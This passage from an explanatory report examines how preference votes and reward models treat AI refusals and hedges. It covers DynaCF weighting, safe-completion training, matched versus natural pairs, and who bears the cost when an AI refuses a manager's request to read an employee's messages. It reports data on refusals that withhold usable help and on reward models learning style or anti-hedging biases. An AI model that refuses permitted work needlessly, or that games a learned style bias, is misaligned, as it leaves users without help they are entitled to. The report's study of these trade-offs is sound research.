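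Holding the prompt constant doesn't make the responses equally useful, so Kireyev's figures include the loss of the answer as well as the reaction to being refused. In one version of GPT-4 Turbo, the penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals had a similar advantage in votes. People can also continue a conversation without approving of it. In one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

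### Training a reward model to rely less on style

Developers can also keep the votes unchanged and adjust how much a reward model learns from each one. Liu and colleagues designed DynaCF to give less weight to pairs where the reward model's preference depends on style.

The method starts from the margin, which is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Fixed rules produce several rewrites of the chosen response that change its formatting, length, tone or wordiness but are meant to keep its content. The reward model scores each rewrite against the same rejected response. The pair's sensitivity is then

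sensitivity = average change in the margin + penalty × share of rewrites that lose

and its weight in training is 1 − sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1.

Suppose the original margin is 0.6, and two rewrites have margins of 0.4 and −0.1. The margin falls by 0.2 and 0.7, an average of 0.45. One of the two rewrites scores below the rejected response, which adds half of the 0.2 penalty and brings the sensitivity to 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The pair then counts a little less than half as much as it otherwise would.

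DynaCF repeats this calculation throughout training, because a reward model's reliance on style develops as it learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the results were worse than with no weights. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench for two sizes of reward model. In the hard pairs, style favours the worse response.

| RM-Bench pairs | 4 billion parameters: standard | 4 billion: DynaCF | 8 billion parameters: standard | 8 billion: DynaCF |
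|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Normal | 74.4% | 78.2% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Hard | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Safety | 80.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 91.3% |

The gains on hard pairs came with almost no loss on easy ones. But on the hard pairs, the smaller model only improved from being misled by style to doing no better than chance.

### Would this erase a hedge that the principle requires?

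DynaCF's rewriting rules could remove hedges, though they aren't aimed at them. Its tone rule replaces confident, flattering or formulaic phrases with neutral ones, and another rule deletes filler. "I can't be sure" could easily be mistaken for a formulaic phrase or filler.

The checks on the rewrites might not catch this. An ordinary chat response has to keep at least 55% of its tokens. In the 84-word candid answer to the tenant, the clause about not being sure without knowing the location and depth of the marks is 15 words long. If a rule led to its deletion, 82% of the words would remain.

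Suppose raters preferred that candid answer to an equally detailed, confident one. Removing the hedge would make the two answers much more alike, and the margin between them would probably shrink. DynaCF would count the change as reliance on style and reduce the pair's weight. Well-matched pairs would lose the most weight, because little besides the hedge separates their answers. If the candid answer were also longer and more useful, the pair would keep more of its margin and weight. Training would then favour confounded pairs over matched ones.

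The tone rule could have the opposite effect when raters chose the confident answer. If that answer's lead depended on assured wording, the pair would count for less, and the reward model might learn less of the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues didn't test hedging, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

A method that preserves a range of preferences may be less likely to erase hedges. When a chatbot trains repeatedly on its own ranked answers, the most popular features gradually crowd out the others. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*. They had GPT-4o infer which features, in areas such as tone, harmlessness and informativeness, explained each original vote. In later rounds they instructed the chatbot to write answers with the same mix of features.

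The resulting model improved on a standard benchmark by about 2 points more than one trained iteratively in the usual way, and it drifted less towards long answers. But the mix depends on how GPT-4o interpreted the original votes. If candid answers lost those votes because they had little substance, the mix would barely include a preference for candour, and the method would preserve that error too.

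Developers who use DynaCF could add a rule that rejects any rewrite that removes a statement of doubt, similar to its existing rules for mathematics, which reject any rewrite that changes a number. Someone would first have to decide which statements the principle covers.

They should also test the reward model before and after training, using the same answer with and without the hedge. The test needs some questions where doubt is justified and some where it isn't, because a reward model that has learned the principle should score the hedged answer higher only when doubt is justified.

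## When is lower usefulness part of what the principle asks?

Even the best refusal to help a manager read an employee's private messages leaves the manager without them. A developer can treat that loss as a flaw to remove before anyone votes or as a necessary result of following the principle, and this choice changes what the votes measure.

### Three kinds of quality gap

Suppose the AI tells the manager, "This raises concerns that I can't get into here." The manager can't tell from this whether the AI objects to investigating at all or only to reading the messages, which is a flaw in the wording that any editor could fix.

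The answer also offers no alternative. Suggesting that the manager ask IT who has exported the client list, for example, would reduce the loss. The rest is a required loss, because no answer can follow the principle and also give the manager a way into her messages.

Many of the sustainability answers that lost heavily in Community Alignment had flaws that could have been fixed while still following the principle. For example, an answer about formal outfits could have recommended a black tuxedo and added that shops rent them. The principle "say plainly when you are unsure" requires only a small loss of usefulness, because it removes just the assurance that the AI had no grounds to give.

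An experiment at OpenAI suggests that much of what refusals usually cost is avoidable. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One learned to either comply or refuse. The other learned to help as much as the safety rules allowed, including by suggesting alternatives. An AI grader then scored the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4:

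| Score | What the response does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives nothing of value, as in a bare refusal |
| 2 | Explains risks or gives general guidance, without helping with the task |
| 3 | Helps with part of the task, or offers concrete alternatives that serve the user's goal |
| 4 | Does the whole task |

On prompts with malicious intent, the second version was about as safe and scored more than a point higher, which is over a third of the distance between a bare refusal and a full answer. Human reviewers compared the two versions on requests related to illicit behaviour and found the second more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first in 30%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly aims to steer a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives while still refusing.

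How much usefulness a response must give up also depends on how the developer words the principle. OpenAI's earlier policy required models to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. The revised policy forbids only responses that would materially lower the barrier to harm, so some of those refusals are no longer required. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate.

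It is safer for developers to score direct help and help through alternatives separately. During training, Yuan and colleagues gave a response a high score if it either did what the user asked or helped indirectly through good alternatives. That encourages better refusals, but a developer who matched pairs on such a score could record a refusal and a full answer as equally helpful, and the data would not show the loss of helpfulness that the principle requires.

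### Confound or consequence

To tell a confound from a consequence of the principle, a developer can ask whether the best possible response that follows the principle would still be less useful. If so, the lower usefulness is a consequence, and people who adopt the principle will have to accept it. Otherwise, it is a confound introduced by whoever wrote the response.

The table applies the earlier choice model to the manager's request, with the same invented weights of 0.8 on the principle (βv) and 1.0 on quality (βq). The gap is how much less useful the refusing response is than a complying one.

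| Refusing response | Gap | Log-odds | Votes for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, no alternatives | 2.0 | −1.2 | 23% |
| Clear, no alternatives | 1.3 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Clear, with the best lawful alternatives | 0.6 | 0.2 | 55% |
| Clear, with an alternative as good as reading the messages | 0 | 0.8 | 69% |

The first two results mix the principle with poor execution. The 55% and the 69% are both legitimate results, but they measure different effects. The 55% reflects the principle's total effect on the vote, including the effect of the help the manager has to give up. The 69% reflects the principle's effect with usefulness held fixed, which social scientists call a controlled direct effect.

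An analyst can't always get the second figure by selecting pairs whose responses were equally useful, because those pairs may involve milder requests than the rest. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016), in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*, warn that researchers often control for a variable that lies between a cause and its effect, and that the usual way of doing so can bias the estimate. They show that, under certain conditions, researchers can avoid this bias by estimating the controlled direct effect.

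Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, explain the choice between the two effects with an election for mayor. If voters see a candidate's race but not party, they guess the party from the race. A researcher can prevent this by stating a randomly chosen party, but the estimate then excludes any effect that race has through party. Reporting only that estimate may understate how much race matters. Many American municipal ballots don't list parties, so the version without parties is closer to a real election.

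Similarly, pairs that include the loss of usefulness the principle requires are closer to what users will meet. The analogy isn't exact, because the voters only guess at the party, while the manager actually loses something.

In this invented example, the difference between the two effects, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, is the effect of the lost help, because raters are assumed to care equally about privacy whatever the alternatives. Real raters might support the refusal more strongly if the company's own records would settle the matter, because reading the messages would then be harder to excuse. The difference would then combine the lost help with a change in how much raters value privacy. Aklin and colleagues make the same point about elections. They repeated the mayoral study and found that the difference between the versions with and without party labels didn't always match the effect that passed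 through party.

### The case for matching

Suppose the public has endorsed the principle "do not help someone read another person's private messages without permission", and a developer collects votes to teach it. Many requests have no good lawful alternative. If the usefulness gap on those requests is 1.5 units, only 33% of raters choose the refusal, even though the raters favour privacy. A reward model trained on their votes learns to prefer the response that helps someone read the messages, which is the opposite of what the developer intended.

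With matched pairs, the refusal wins 69% of the votes, so the labels train the model on the value that people endorsed. The model already learns from the developer's other data that useful answers are good, so rewarding usefulness in the privacy pairs as well would count it twice.

Ordinary votes may also underrepresent values that matter only occasionally. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reasons for choosing one response over another with general statements about how AI should behave. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the reasons and 10.7% of the statements, and words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the statements. Words related to directness were more common in the reasons (14.2%) than in the statements (8.3%).

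The reasons and statements came from different datasets, so the people and prompts differed. But Bell and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: a value rarely comes up in use if the models already respect it or few requests put it at risk. Most people never ask a chatbot how to get into someone else's messages, so their everyday votes are weak evidence of what it should do when asked.

The weakness of this case is that teaching the value and usefulness separately doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict. From the matched pairs, a reward model learns to prefer the refusal when both responses are equally useful. From the general data, it learns to prefer the more useful answer. The manager's request involves both, and the outcome may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as how many pairs of each kind the developer included.

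A developer can set the balance explicitly instead. Yuan and colleagues score each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiply the two scores. A completely helpful response with a safety score of 0.8 therefore earns the same reward as a completely safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.8. The rule is clear, but the developers chose it without a public vote.

### The case against matching

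As with the statements on Polis, people can endorse the privacy of messages without giving up any help for it. Bell and colleagues found signs that people give such agreement easily. They compared two lists of ten principles. An AI model had inferred one from people's votes on responses. Half the principles in the other came from the reasons people gave for their votes, and half from general statements about AI. Fifty people rated six principles each, one at a time. On a five-point scale, personal agreement averaged 4.57 for the first list and 4.44 for the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

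Another 51 people compared the complete lists, and 41 of them preferred the second for their own use. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its principles. A simpler explanation may be that average agreement was so near the top of the scale that neither list had much room to score higher than the other. Readers who see both lists can also notice what one leaves out, and one participant pointed out that only the second dealt with false or harmful information.

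Rating principles one at a time can therefore show which ones people reject, but it is a poor way to find out which ones they would put first. "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" was on the first list and "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" was on the second. A person can agree with both, but the two conflict when someone asks for a detailed explanation of something harmful.

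Comparing whole lists is more demanding, but it didn't require anyone to accept a less useful answer either. Some participants evidently considered a possible loss of usefulness anyway. In 10 of the 20 written explanations from people who favoured the first list, participants said they expected it to produce more direct answers.

People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that people define even a widely shared value such as truthfulness in conflicting ways, and that they openly disagree about how strict an AI's safety limits should be. "Respect privacy" could mean never opening an employee's messages, or opening them only with good evidence.

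Opponents of matching can add that the loss of usefulness is part of what the public is choosing. When the answers are equally useful, 69% of raters choose the refusal. The figure falls to 55% with the best lawful alternatives, and to 33% for requests without a good alternative. A developer who published only the first figure, as proof that the public wants refusals, would create a false impression of agreement. The votes would be real, but many people who asked for this kind of help would never get the equally useful refusal that the raters saw.

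Still, people may sincerely endorse a value even if they don't act on it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Over 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they wrote. Among equally concerned users, those who did know took more steps to protect themselves. Many may have cared about privacy without knowing there was anything to pay for.

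### Who bears the cost

The manager loses some help if the AI refuses, and the employee loses her privacy if it doesn't. A rater who imagines typing the request feels only the manager's loss, which may be why the participants recruited by Zheng and colleagues preferred full compliance. The employee isn't in the conversation and doesn't vote, so a low vote for refusing may show only that people dislike giving up help to protect someone else.

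Asking raters to imagine being the employee may not be enough. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked people in the United States and Britain whether public servants or an AI program should decide welfare claims. The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. On average, Americans accepted a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved, and British participants accepted 5 points.

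Within those averages, welfare claimants, who depended on the decisions, were about 6 points less willing than others to let the AI decide, on a 100-point scale. In the British study, people who weren't claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even though they earned money for accurate guesses. Claimants predicted the others' answers almost perfectly. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, didn't clearly improve people's guesses about claimants.

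These differences are modest. Most raters of the manager's request will have been employees, but few will have had a manager read their private messages. A developer who wants the employee's point of view should recruit people who have been through something similar, and report their votes separately.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, considers choosing principles for AI from behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where people don't know what position they will occupy in society. To balance the two sides, a developer could approximate this by telling raters that a coin toss will decide whether they are the manager or the employee. They would then have to consider the possibility that the employee is innocent and that the manager reads her messages needlessly. The approximation would be rough because raters still know which role they usually have in life.

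Averaging everyone's interests can also leave one person badly off. Suppose access to the messages benefits the manager and four business partners by 0.6 units each and harms the employee by 2. The gains total 3, so an AI that maximised the sum would comply. If it had to follow a rule that nobody may lose more than 1 unit, it would refuse however many partners there were.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximise total welfare under limits of this kind. They apply the limits to how a person or group fares across all of an AI's decisions, and they assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the same measurable features. To use their method, a developer would also have to know the preferences of everyone it protects, and can't learn these from managers' votes.

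### How much quality is the principle worth?

The choice model gives the price that raters would accept. They are evenly split when the value of following the principle exactly offsets the lost quality:

βv − βq × quality given up = 0

quality given up = βv ÷ βq = 0.8 ÷ 1.0 = 0.8

On average, these raters would give up to 0.8 units of quality for a response that follows the principle. The best refusal to the manager is 0.6 units lower in quality, so it wins narrowly, but a refusal that is 1.5 units lower loses.

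Zou did the same calculation with money. Participants chose between hypothetical AI plans that varied in price and how the company handled their data. Dividing the weight on each feature by the weight on price gave a value of $11.20 a month for keeping human reviewers out of conversations, but only $2.97 for keeping conversations out of training data. Nobody paid, so the amounts are better evidence of how people rank the features than of what they would spend.

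The size of a unit of quality, unlike that of a dollar, depends on the scale a survey uses. If the developer had scored answers from 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 10, the same preference would appear as about 0.36 units. The figure is hard to interpret unless the developer also explains how answers one unit apart differ. In the tenant's case, an answer with the itemised list, the receipts and the photos scored one unit higher than an answer without them.

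That unit may not apply to the manager's case. Raters might mind an answer that withholds what they asked for much more than one that omits three useful details, even if a scorer gives both the same mark. A developer who estimates βq from ordinary differences in quality could then overestimate how much help people would give up for a refusal.

How much people will give up for a principle can also depend on the subject. In Zou's survey, the value of avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks, while the value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed about the same. Raters might likewise accept a larger loss of usefulness to protect an employee's medical records than to protect her lunch plans.

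An average of 0.8 may also not describe any individual rater. Suppose every rater has a βq of 1.0, half have a βv of 2.0, and the other half have a βv of −0.4. The first half would prefer that the AI refuse unless refusing lowered quality by more than 2 units. The second half would prefer that the AI open the messages even if refusing didn't lower quality at all.

The ratio also doesn't show how strongly raters feel. Weights of 0.16 and 0.2 also give 0.8, but raters with those weights would choose the refusal over an equally useful answer only 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the original raters. The ratio becomes very imprecise when the votes don't give a precise estimate of βq. If βv is 0.8 and βq could be anything from 0.2 to 1.8, the ratio could be anything from 0.4 to 4 units.

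The formula also assumes that enough usefulness can outweigh any principle. Some people think an AI should never open someone's private messages for a manager, whatever the business stands to lose, so for them there is no trade-off rate between usefulness and privacy to estimate.

### Collecting both kinds of pair

A developer can use both matched pairs and pairs in which the refusing response is naturally less useful. For the manager, one scenario could specify that the company's export log records where each file went, so the lawful route works as well as reading the messages. In another, the log would record only who exported the list. The request stays the same, and the refusing response changes only in how much the log can reveal. Both refusing responses should be as well written as the complying ones.

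With the invented weights, the refusal would win 69% of the votes in the first scenario and 55% in the second. The developer should publish both figures along with the size of the loss in the second scenario. Training on both kinds of pair also helps the reward model, because the gap in usefulness now varies. The model can learn that refusing is preferable when it loses little usefulness, and how large a loss raters will accept.

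Aklin and colleagues propose a design that could check this. They divide participants at random into three groups. Applied to AI responses, the first group would vote on pairs in which the developer varied the principle and usefulness separately. The second would judge how useful the natural responses are, without voting, and the third would vote on the natural pairs. If the first two groups' answers don't predict the third group's votes, something in the model is wrong, such as the assumption that raters value privacy equally in both scenarios.

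Asking reviewers about the trade-off directly also helps. In OpenAI's human evaluation, reviewers rated the safety of both responses, chose the more helpful one, and then chose the one that better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm. On balance, they usually preferred the responses from the model trained to help within the safety rules. But both models had safety training, so the result mainly shows which approach to safety people prefer, and is much weaker evidence of how much help they would give up for safety.

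Finally, the developer should collect votes from the different people involved. Suppose that on the natural pairs, 45% of people who manage staff choose the refusal, compared with 75% of people whose employers have read their messages. With equal numbers in each group, the average is 60%. The developer could use that average, give more weight to the people with more to lose, or set a limit on what an employee can lose. The votes don't determine which of these is right, so the developer should say which it used and why.
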